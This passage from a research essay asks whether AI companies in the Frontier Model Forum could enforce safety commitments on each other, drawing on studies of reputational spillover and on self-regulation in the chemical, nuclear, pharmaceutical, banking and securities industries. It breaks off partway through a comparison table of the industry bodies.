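If AI companies behave like these governments, they will tolerate a member that breaks a safety promise as long as it remains useful in other ways. They are more likely to punish a company that damages the coalition, for instance by leaking information that Forum members share or by sabotaging their lobbying. Such a sanction would show that members defend their common interests, but not that they enforce their safety commitments.

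### Where the parallel with companies fails

The EU could hurt Hungary by withholding money it was paying to the country. In the Forum, members pay the organisation, so a suspended company would save its fee. The closest substitute would be for members to withhold something they supply to each other, such as computing power, but agreeing to do so could break competition law. Governments face no such legal restriction when they agree to punish another government.

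International organisations also have staff whose job is to uphold the rules. The European Commission can investigate a government and propose a penalty, so no member state has to accuse another. The Forum's director, by contrast, answers to a board representing the companies he would have to investigate.

Political alliances have no exact equivalent among AI developers. All the members of the Forum compete with each other, so a company facing sanctions cannot count on many allies. Investment may protect a company in a similar way to an alliance, because Amazon and Google would lose money if a sanction damaged Anthropic. But companies have a commercial reason to accuse each other that governments lack.

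Voters also had to notice what Fidesz was doing before politicians turned against it. Hungarian journalists, judges and opposition parties reported how the government was treating them, and the new constitution was public. Unless someone inside an AI company reports a careless test, other AI companies will feel little of the pressure that finally turned Germany's conservatives against Fidesz.

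## Statistical studies of reputational spillover and of codes without penalties in industry

When an accident at one company becomes public, investors soon estimate how much it will cost other companies, so changes in those companies' share prices can be used to estimate s, the harm from reputational spillover in the condition for punishing. Much of this research concerns the American chemical industry, whose trade association ran a safety and environmental code for more than a decade and, by its own account, expelled no one for breaking it.

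### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share price did after some news with what it would probably have done otherwise. Researchers first use the months before the event to work out how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose a chemical company's shares usually rise or fall by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. A rival's plant explodes on a day when the market rises by 1%, so we would expect the company's shares to gain 1.2%. If they gain only 0.2%, the other percentage point is an abnormal loss. In symbols, with R for the share's return that day, M for the market's return, and a and b estimated from the earlier months:

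abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which researchers treat as investors' estimate of the damage.

The method assumes that investors react quickly and sensibly, and that no other news affects the same companies during the days studied. Because share prices move for many reasons, one company's reaction is weak evidence, so researchers average over many companies and events. Accidents suit the method because managers do not choose their timing.

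An abnormal loss can reflect more than damage to reputation. Investors may sell a rival's shares because they expect stricter laws or more expensive insurance, even if they think no worse of the rival. Either way, the rival has a reason to want fewer accidents at other companies.

### What one chemical accident cost other companies

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Five years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tested whether Bhopal had made American chemical companies more vulnerable to each other's accidents, and whether the code had reduced that vulnerability.

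The researchers searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and found 359 possible accidents, of which they kept 92. They dropped accidents with incomplete reports, accidents that hurt nobody, and accidents that coincided with other important company news. They also left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured the five-day abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all.

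The companies responsible lost about 1% of their value on average. Other companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry also lost value, but the amount depended on the period.

| Period | Loss to another company in the same branch after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

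The average accident in the sample injured three or four workers. For a company worth $10 billion, a 1.1% loss from a fairly small accident at another company's plant is $110 million.

Managers at the time described the same problem. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that involved chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled that the industry had learned from Bhopal that even the company with the best record would suffer from another company's accident.

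The estimate for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable. Only about 4% of the 30,751 company-accident pairs come from that period, probably from about four accidents. The whole sample also contains less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because all the returns that follow one accident cover the same five days. The contrast between the late 1980s and the 1990s is better supported, though it still relies on fewer than 20 accidents from the late 1980s.

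Barnett and King tested whether spillover shrank in the 1990s because people were forgetting Bhopal. They added the time since Bhopal to their model, and it explained little. Comparing accidents at members and non-members of the trade association gives better evidence. Before the code, an accident at a member cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the code, this extra harm disappeared, whereas fading memories should have softened the reaction to both kinds of accident.

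When a member had an accident, the code protected companies outside the association as much as those inside it. This protection was therefore a collective good in Olson's sense, and non-members received it without paying dues or filing reports.

Barnett and King think members achieved this mainly by talking to people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and companies helped one another respond to emergencies. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant reported being much less afraid of it but still expected occasional accidents. Their explanation is plausible, but Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated.

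### Which companies investors blame

Accounting scandals show a similar pattern. In *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (2015), Paruchuri and Misangyi examined 84 cases from 2004 in which an American company corrected its published accounts because of irregularities. They followed the shares of 725 large and medium-sized companies on the day of each announcement and the day before. Shares of companies in the culprit's industry lost 0.27% relative to those in other industries. An investment analyst told them that analysts check whether other firms in the industry could have done the same thing.

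Innocent companies lost more when the culprit was large, and had no detectable losses when its annual sales were below about $1 billion. Large bystanders also lost more than small ones. For a coalition, this means that a breach by a leading member does the most damage and that the other leading members suffer the most from it. In the condition for punishing, s is therefore highest when the offender's departure would also hurt the coalition most.

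When a government was already investigating the culprit, its competitors had no significant losses. Paruchuri and Misangyi suggest that an investigation helps investors blame particular people rather than the whole industry. If that is right, members of a coalition might not need to distance themselves from an offender that a regulator is investigating. Dismissing employees at the guilty company made no significant difference, so a coalition may not be able to clear its name by removing the culprit. But only about five of the 84 cases involved an investigation and seven or eight involved dismissals, so neither result is strong.

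The effect on other companies was also brief, and it was gone when the researchers extended the period to five days, as in the chemical study. A company that expects a rival's scandal to cost it money for two days has little reason to start a disciplinary case that would take months.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon accident seems to have done little harm to most of BP's competitors. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig, which BP was leasing, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, studied the accident's effects on BP and other oil companies up to 2017.

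They measured reputation with surveys by the polling company YouGov, which scores brands from −100 to +100. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how BP would have scored without the accident, comparing it with a weighted mix of other brands whose scores had moved like BP's until then. BP's score fell more than 50 points below this mix. It recovered about half of the loss within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017.

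The researchers then built a similar comparison for each of eight other oil brands, using only brands from outside the industry. For each oil brand, they divided the typical gap between the brand and its comparison after the accident by the typical gap before it. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the accident had changed the brand's standing. BP's ratio was over 12, while the highest among the other eight was 1.01. Even Arco, which BP had owned since 2000, showed no damage. People apparently blamed the brand named in the news, but not other oil brands, even one that BP owned.

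McGuire and colleagues also found no significant effect on the share returns of other oil companies, but this is much weaker evidence. BP's shares ended the period roughly where they started, while those of its comparison group grew by about 200%. Even that gap was not statistically significant, since 36 of the 187 companies in the comparison group diverged further from their own comparison groups. A method that cannot confirm a loss at BP would almost certainly miss a 1% loss at Chevron. It also follows returns over years, whereas the chemical study covers five days.

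Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, looked at share prices nearer the time of the spill and found a spillover in part of the industry. Share prices of oil and gas companies as a whole did not react, but those of companies that drilled offshore in American waters fell. Of the 27 offshore drillers in the sample, 23 mentioned the spill in their next annual reports, compared with 19 of the 130 other companies. The drillers had reason to worry, because the US government had stopped issuing permits for new deepwater wells for six months. Shares fell less for drillers that had already published more about their environmental risks.

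A company can benefit from a rival's disaster. Heflin and Wallace cite earlier research finding that other oil companies' shares rose after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Investors, at least, treated s as negative for those companies.

Other oil companies criticised BP. According to McGuire and colleagues, Shell expressed distress, defended offshore drilling, and suggested that the accident would not have happened if Shell had been in charge. Exxon Mobil and Chevron took a similar line. The criticism protected their own names, required almost nothing of them, and did not commit them to enforcing anything. The researchers report that several companies founded a joint firm to contain future spills and that the industry's trade association improved its safety standards, but that no code like Responsible Care followed.

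The oil and chemical results are easier to reconcile if spillover depends on how well outsiders can tell companies apart. Drivers see BP's name on its petrol stations, but most chemical companies sell to other manufacturers, and industry polls in the 1980s found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between them. Spillover also seems to depend more on sharing the dangerous activity than on sharing the industry. It hit oil companies that drilled offshore and chemical companies with plants in the branch where the accident had happened. OpenAI and Google are at least as recognisable as BP, so a scandal at one might not affect the other's customers but still frighten investors about every company whose models have the same dangerous ability.

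### What Responsible Care asked of its members

By 1989 the chemical industry had become very unpopular. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Large companies concluded that they could not repair the industry's reputation alone, and its trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

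The code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices covered community relations, pollution, process and worker safety, the transport of chemicals, and what customers did with them. The code prescribed activities rather than results. For example, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could choose how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a programme to save office paper could have qualified. The Seoul commitments leave AI companies similar freedom.

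Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association had a written policy of revoking the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has published no such rule. But the association's directors, who would have applied the policy, were executives of member companies, and one of them described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

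At first, nobody outside the association could check much. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that only a consultant knew how each company was doing, and that companies had no deadline for putting the code into practice. The association then tightened the system in steps.

| Year | What the association changed |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Offered members an optional review of their management systems |
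| 1996 | Set a deadline of the end of 1999, and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board |
| 1998 | Required each company to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly |
| 2000 | Decided to rank members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them |

About half of the members had taken the optional review by July 2000. The reviewers checked that a company had a procedure, such as a plan for transport accidents, but not that the procedure worked. The company owned the report and could keep it private.

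King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code, and Nash reported in 2002 that this was the association's official position. Nash adds that some companies reportedly resigned when board members and staff pressed them to improve. A resignation under pressure can amount to a quiet expulsion, so the official count of zero probably understates what happened. Barnett and King also mention a report that the association eventually disciplined some lax members. Still, Nash's evidence rules out frequent or public expulsions during the code's first decade or so.

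Members were stricter with the companies that carried and distributed their chemicals. Nash reports that when researchers interviewed managers at 16 medium-sized members in 1995, all 16 companies had begun to audit their carriers' safety, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. A manufacturer could do this alone, without a vote, and could usually find another distributor. (The distributors' own association later terminated memberships, which the chemical manufacturers' association says it never did.) Some authors believe that large chemical companies put similar pressure on fellow members, who are often also their suppliers, but Barnett and King found only a few anecdotes to support this.

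### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

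Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved significantly more slowly, in the statistical sense. King and Lenox then compared each company or plant with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison uses little data, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after the code began.

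Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry as a whole did fall by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest as one interpretation that the code drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, set out to improve on this study. They doubted some of its data on changes in factory size, which came partly from a ratio that factories reported inconsistently. A factory whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They were more concerned about selection, because the companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution.

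Their solution relies on a company joining as a whole while each of its plants pollutes separately. If local politicians force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has already done some of the work. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. So if plants like the one in Louisiana become dirtier or cleaner when their owners have this kind of reason to join, membership is the likely cause. Economists call the outside pressure an instrumental variable. The argument fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana, although the researchers ran statistical checks for this.

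The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution because an earlier draft with a smaller sample found no average effect in most of its calculations, and a rise of 7 to 9% in the intensity of air pollution in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

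### How far to trust the comparisons

The dirtiest companies had the most to gain from joining, and King and Lenox found that members tended to pollute more than other companies in their branch of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. This could bias a simple comparison of members with non-members in either direction. The code would look less effective than it was if companies joined for help because they found it hard to cut pollution, or more effective if they joined to get credit for cleanups they had already planned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that the first kind of selection was more common.

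Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox point out that members' slower improvement might then reflect diminishing returns, because a plant that is already fairly clean has fewer easy improvements left. Comparing each plant with itself over time should remove the reporting bias if it stayed constant.

A more serious problem is that the code may have affected non-members. If it led campaigners and regulators to press non-members harder, and those firms cleaned up as a result, then comparing members with non-members would miss a benefit to the public. The comparison could then show that members did no better than non-members, but not that the country would have been equally polluted without the code.

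Finally, Responsible Care covered more than toxic emissions. The interviews with 16 companies found the clearest changes in relations with local communities and in the treatment of distributors, neither of which appears in emissions data. Some managers said that the code had barely affected them, while others called it a new way of thinking, so an average effect close to zero could conceal improvement at some companies and backsliding at others.

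### Audits without a penalty

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member, one of the remedies critics had called for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this worked. The study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change elsewhere in the industry. On average, certification had no detectable effect.

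Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) asked the same question about accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, using data on 1,136 plants over the same years. They found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The result did not change when they accounted for companies choosing whether to join.

Both studies estimate what certification added to a code that already existed, so they do not show what the code itself achieved. A non-significant result also does not prove that certification had no effect, especially on accidents, which are rare enough that a study could easily miss a modest improvement. A separate 2013 study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that accidents became less frequent at members' plants under Responsible Care before certification was introduced. The code may therefore have made plants safer without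 reducing their emissions. Companies already have strong reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy equipment and injure staff, but few to reduce legal pollution.

The auditors may have made little difference because they checked procedures, as the reviewers in the 1990s had done, which would have let a company pass while polluting as much as before. It may also be that a bad report had few consequences. An auditor hired by a coalition of AI companies would gather the evidence, but somebody would still have to act on it.

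Regulators can supply the missing pressure. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

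The last finding is a problem for Responsible Care, which attracted many of the heavier polluters. The finding about surveillance also makes it harder to credit peers when a code succeeds, because a company that keeps its word while inspectors are visiting may do so out of fear of the inspectors, without any pressure from fellow members.

### Can a code weaken the motive to enforce it?

Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation without making members cleaner than other companies. If so, it may also have reduced members' reasons for punishing each other, because calming the public removed much of the harm that enforcement was supposed to prevent. In the late 1980s, another average accident in the industry would have cost a hypothetical chemical company worth $10 billion about $110 million. If punishing a careless member cut the chance of such an accident by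 ten percentage points, the punishment was worth $11 million to the company. In the 1990s the same accident would have cost it almost nothing, so it would have gained almost no benefit from punishing the member.

Michael Givel, whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used the association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was meant as a publicity campaign to keep regulation away. King and Lenox argue more generally that chemical companies with a shared bad reputation can try to change public opinion without reducing their pollution, whereas fishermen who overfish a shared stock have to deal with the overfishing itself or run out of fish.

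But Barnett and King studied accidents, while the studies that found no improvement measured emissions. If accidents did become less frequent at members' plants, investors in the 1990s may have had good reason to worry less about them. The code would then have reduced spillover partly by changing what companies did.

Barnett and King also based their estimates on ordinary accidents and left out Bhopal, so the estimates do not measure what another disaster on that scale would have cost the industry in the 1990s. A company might care little about a rival's small fires and still want to expel a member that seemed likely to kill thousands of people. AI companies may also care more about the worst case than the average one.

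The timing fits the argument less well, because the association tightened enforcement after spillover had become negligible, when on this reasoning it should have lost interest. It set a deadline, identified the laggards, ranked its members and finally made audits compulsory. By then it had other reasons to act. Barnett and King attribute a later change in the programme's leadership partly to published research suggesting that the code had not reduced members' pollution. Customers also wanted more than a promise. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under an international environmental standard, and Ford doubted that the association's own reviews were good enough.

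A code seems to protect its members only as long as outsiders believe in it. Members can ignore a breach that nobody else knows about, but they have to respond once researchers or customers start to ask whether the code has any effect. The chemical industry faced those questions because the law required its factories to publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought research like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Under the White House commitments, AI companies have to publish only the system cards they write themselves.

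## Industries whose associations did punish members

Four industry bodies have punished members much more severely than the chemical industry's association did. One helped force out the top executives of an electricity company. Another suspended a company whose British head had recently been the industry body's president. A third decided which banks got help during a panic, and a fourth routinely removes people from their profession.

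### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, similarly says that the utilities supported INPO because they recognised that any one of them could affect all the rest.

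Members promised to meet INPO's performance objectives and to let its teams inspect their plants. Around 2010 a team of about 20 people visited each plant every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two more on site.

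INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president revealed them all to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it then and there. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. This reward resembled the lunches and newspaper acknowledgements in Oliver's fund-raising example.

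Good grades also lowered a utility's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that insures the plants against damage. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and might have lost its cover. By 2010 no utility had tried to leave. Poor performance therefore cost a utility money without any other utility having to volunteer to punish it.

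Inspection on this scale is expensive. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. INPO matched the industry's salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected. In January 2026, it still had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO's best-known confrontation with a member was over the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The letter survives in the regulator's files because the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it.

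INPO's inspectors had reported declining performance at Peach Bottom as early as December 1984, and after their next visit a year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. It kept running for more than a year after that, and in late 1986 INPO even raised the grade to a 4.

People outside INPO discovered the misconduct that led to the plant's closure. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room staff more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, without result, so they went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Stello (1988), the Commission's executive director, recounts in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the Commission confirmed reports of operators sleeping or leaving the control room unattended, and ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987. One witness in the company's internal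 investigation described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO took its concerns past the managers to Philadelphia Electric's board. It had no power to dismiss anyone, and Pate's letter contains no threat of expulsion. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that any improvements at the plant were unlikely to last, because head office had not changed its approach. INPO inspected again in September and returned the plant to the lowest grade. When the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave way.

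In the January letter, Pate blamed senior management and pointed out that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

Four days later Philadelphia Electric announced that Austin would retire early. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, Linville (1988), an official at the Commission, recorded the change as a response to INPO's letter. In March the chief executive, James Everett, also announced his retirement, although he would stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). The Commission also gave the company the largest fine it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

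This was a real peer sanction, but it depended on the state more than the outcome suggests. Pate had criticised the same managers in January 1986, while the plant was running, and they responded with improvement plans and what he called a defensive posture. Two years later the plant was shut and the company needed the regulator's permission to restart it, so the board could hardly ignore a letter that was also going to the regulator.

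American utilities in the 1980s were also mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer on loan from another utility could report problems at Peach Bottom without being suspected of trying to take its operator's customers. An engineer from Google inspecting OpenAI would find it harder to avoid that suspicion because the two companies compete.

Peer inspection did not catch everything either. In 2002, more than two decades after INPO began operating, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a cavity in its reactor vessel lid, where acid had eaten through the metal. An NRC task force blamed the plant's operators, the industry and the NRC itself for not learning enough from earlier experience.

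### British drug companies and an independent complaints body

Drug companies compete directly for prescriptions, yet their British trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), has repeatedly suspended large members. Its members promise to follow a code on how they promote prescription medicines to health professionals. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) handles complaints independently of the association, as Clifford Chance's *ABPI trade association member suspended for two years* (2023) explains.

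In June 2021 someone sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post that offered pharmacies free training in weight management. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Saxenda, had paid for the course. It had also offered to pay for a document that would let people who completed the training supply Saxenda without a prescription for each patient. PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3525/6/21* shows that the sponsorship covered up to 13,000 health professionals at £13.70 each.

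The complainant was anonymous. Novo Nordisk denied every charge, called the complaint malicious, and suspected that the complainant was acting with their current employer, another drug company. If that suspicion was right, a competitor had used the code to attack Novo Nordisk, as the theory would lead us to expect from rivals.

The suspicion did not protect Novo Nordisk, because the PMCPA could judge the evidence for itself. The sponsorship contract allowed the company's staff to attend the training and receive participants' details for follow-up. A panel decided that the course was disguised promotion and that the free document was an inducement to prescribe or recommend the drug. An independent judge can therefore act on a rival's accusation without trusting the rival's motives.

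Novo Nordisk appealed against most of the findings and lost. The appeal board publicly reprimanded it and reported it to the ABPI's board, which ordered an audit and then, in March 2023, suspended the company for two years. An independent body had established the breach, but the association's board, to which Novo Nordisk had belonged, chose the penalty. Its British general manager had stepped down as the association's president a month before the suspension, according to the news story *Novo Nordisk hit with two-year suspension from UK pharma group* (2023).

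Novo Nordisk lost its place in all the ABPI's groups and its access to the association's information and briefings. It could still sell its medicines. It also remained subject to the code and had to undergo two more audits and report to the board every quarter. The ABPI said this was only the eighth time in 40 years that it had issued such a significant sanction.

The PMCPA's case numbers appear to run in sequence, which would make this about the 3,525th case. Eight suspensions would then be no more than one for every 440 cases. Many complaints fail, so the share of proven breaches that led to suspension must be higher, but the ABPI still reserves suspension for exceptional cases.

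The suspension did not produce quick results. In April 2024 the ABPI's board doubted whether Novo Nordisk's global management had taken the matter seriously enough. The company also had to answer for another breach during its suspension, after it found and admitted that it had failed to disclose almost £8 million in payments to the health sector (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*).

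In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to restore Novo Nordisk's full membership. ABPI (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying it was right that the company's "peers held them accountable". Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group after ‘sustained improvements’* reports that the details of the audits are confidential. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the board's judgment that the company had changed.

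In 2006 the ABPI suspended Abbott Laboratories for at least six months after an anonymous complaint about its hospitality to health professionals. FDAnews' *ABPI Suspends Abbott's Membership* cites British press reports that sales representatives had paid for adult entertainment. In 2016 the association suspended the Japanese company Astellas for a year because senior managers had tried to cover up breaches of the code, according to PMLive's *Compliance cover-up sees Astellas suspended from ABPI*.

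Audits of Astellas then found further failings, including poor training of nurses who supported patients. PMCPA's *Astellas UK’s suspension from membership of the ABPI extended* (2017) announced that the suspension would last another 12 months. According to RAPS's *ABPI Extends Astellas UK Suspension for 12 More Months*, the association said it had not expelled the company because Astellas's European and global management and its new British head had all committed to improving. The association increased the penalty in steps, as Ostrom's irrigators did.

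Abbott, Astellas and Novo Nordisk are all large multinationals, which counts against the prediction that coalitions spare their biggest members. This is partly because the penalty is mild. A suspended company misses meetings and gets bad publicity, but it has little reason to keep fighting the association. Britain's medicines regulator also enforces advertising law, so leaving the ABPI would not free a company from all control.

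### Roche stays away for seven years

Roche left the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). A former employee had complained to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), citing an article in the *Financial Times*. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *ABPI suspends Roche for breach of code* summarises the allegations that Roche had sold large quantities of its obesity drug Xenical to an operator of private diet clinics and had agreed to give the operator £55,000 to buy another clinic. In 2008 the association suspended Roche for at least six months.

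Roche could have returned from its temporary suspension in 2009, but it refused. It rejoined only in 2016, according to Pharmafile's *ABPI welcomes Roche back into the fold eight years after suspension* (2016), which quotes a Roche spokeswoman's earlier statement that the decision had nothing to do with the code. That may be true, since a company might also decide after a few months outside an association that it doesn't need to belong.

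Roche and Novo Nordisk broke the same association's code while promoting a weight-loss drug. Novo Nordisk received a much longer suspension but came back on time, so the severity of the penalty doesn't explain why Roche left. Perhaps the two companies valued membership differently, or their managers reacted differently to the humiliation.

The association suspended Astellas about two months before Roche's return became news, so losing Roche had not permanently deterred it from suspending members. But it had suspended no one in the eight years between Roche and Astellas, perhaps because the board had become more cautious or because members had behaved better.

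### The New York Clearing House

A New York bank in the late nineteenth century had much more to lose from exclusion than Roche did. Banks constantly received cheques drawn on one another, and from 1853 the New York Clearing House Association gave its members a central place to settle them. It also provided emergency credit. Ordinary depositors could not tell a sound bank from a weak one, so one bank's failure could start runs that destroyed others. Yue and Ingram treat the Clearing House as the industry's own response to this danger in the decades before the United States had a central bank.

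Members of the Clearing House promised to keep high reserves. They reported their condition every week, and the Clearing House could audit their books at any time, for instance in response to a rumour. There were only 50 to 60 members, all in the same city, and bankers had the expertise to value each other's assets. A breach was therefore much easier to detect than careless safety testing at an AI company.

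The Clearing House's members ran it themselves and could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. The heaviest loss for such a bank was access to emergency credit. At first the Clearing House had pooled members' reserves, but careful banks gained nothing by contributing, and reckless ones could take more risks at the others' expense. From the 1870s it lent out certificates instead. During a panic, a bank could use these certificates to settle its debts to other members and keep its cash for depositors. The borrowing bank paid 6 to 10% interest to the banks that provided the credit, which made it worthwhile for them to help and discouraged banks from borrowing more than they needed.

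The system seems to have worked. Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's rate of failure by 56%, after allowing for differences between members and non-members. Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole also failed less often after the Clearing House began to regulate, so non-members benefited too. The Clearing House issued certificates eight times before the panic of 1907 and lost no money on them.

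In October 1907 the Mercantile National Bank, which held $11.5 million in deposits, asked the other members for help. Its president had misused its capital to speculate in a copper company's shares. The members agreed to rescue the bank if all its directors resigned, according to USGenNet's *The Panic of 1907*. *Vote of No Confidence*, a book chapter about the panic, counts three banks tied to the speculators Heinze and Morse that received conditional aid that week.

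A bank could fail if the Clearing House refused to help it. FinHist's *New Amsterdam (New York, NY)* reproduces a January 1908 newspaper report in which the final blow to that bank was the Clearing House's announcement that it would give no more aid. Members could thus decide whether a competitor survived, a far greater power than any the Frontier Model Forum has.

The Clearing House refused help to outsiders as well as to reckless members. Trust companies began competing with the banks for deposits and loans in the 1890s, and the Clearing House excluded them. When the panic spread to the trust companies, it refused to help them, which made the crisis significantly worse. Their exclusion was not a punishment for breaking the members' rules, because they had never been members.

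Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, see this as part of a longer change in which large and powerful banks had, by the turn of the century, turned the association into a means of promoting their own interests against rivals outside it. The leading banks could use the same benefit that made members obey to harm their competitors, and no higher authority could stop them. The public reaction to the panic led to reform, and the new Federal Reserve took over the regulation of commercial banks in 1914.

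### American brokers and their compulsory regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by the federal government, punishes misconduct in the American securities industry. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Firms and their staff must follow FINRA's rules as well as securities law. Its examiners look for breaches, and customers and firms also report them.

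If the case goes to a hearing, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry normally decide it. They can fine or suspend a firm or an individual broker, expel the firm, or bar the broker from working for any member. A bar ends most brokers' careers. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, and finally to a court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

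FINRA typically bars or suspends hundreds of people a year and expels far fewer firms. Those people are a small share of the several hundred thousand registered brokers, and nobody knows how many brokers broke the rules. But FINRA's record shows that a body with paid investigators and legal authority can impose punishments routinely, whereas the ABPI uses its heaviest sanctions about once every five years.

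It is debatable whether FINRA's sanctions count as peer sanctions. The industry funds FINRA and has people on its hearing panels, but full-time staff bring the cases, so no competitor has to volunteer to do it. Members also have almost no option to leave, because a firm that resigned in protest could no longer do business with the public. The expected loss to other members from a departure, e·v in the condition for punishing, is therefore close to zero.

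### What the cases have in common

The table compares the four bodies, and treats Roche separately because the same association got such a different result.

| Body and offender | Valuable benefit to withhold | Independent judge | State behind it | Offender's size | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO and Philadelphia Electric | Good grades, which lower insurance costs | Partly: permanent staff and inspectors from other utilities, under a board of industry executives | Yes: the regulator had shut the plant | Large utility with two nuclear plants | Hard: the insurer might withdraw cover |
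| ABPI and Novo Nordisk | Information, influence and good standing | Yes for the breach; the association's board chose the penalty | Yes: law on advertising medicines | Large multinational | Easy, but the company stayed |
| New York Clearing House and the Mercantile National Bank | Settlement and emergency credit | No: other banks decided | Very little before 1914 | $11.5 million in deposits | Almost impossible in a panic |
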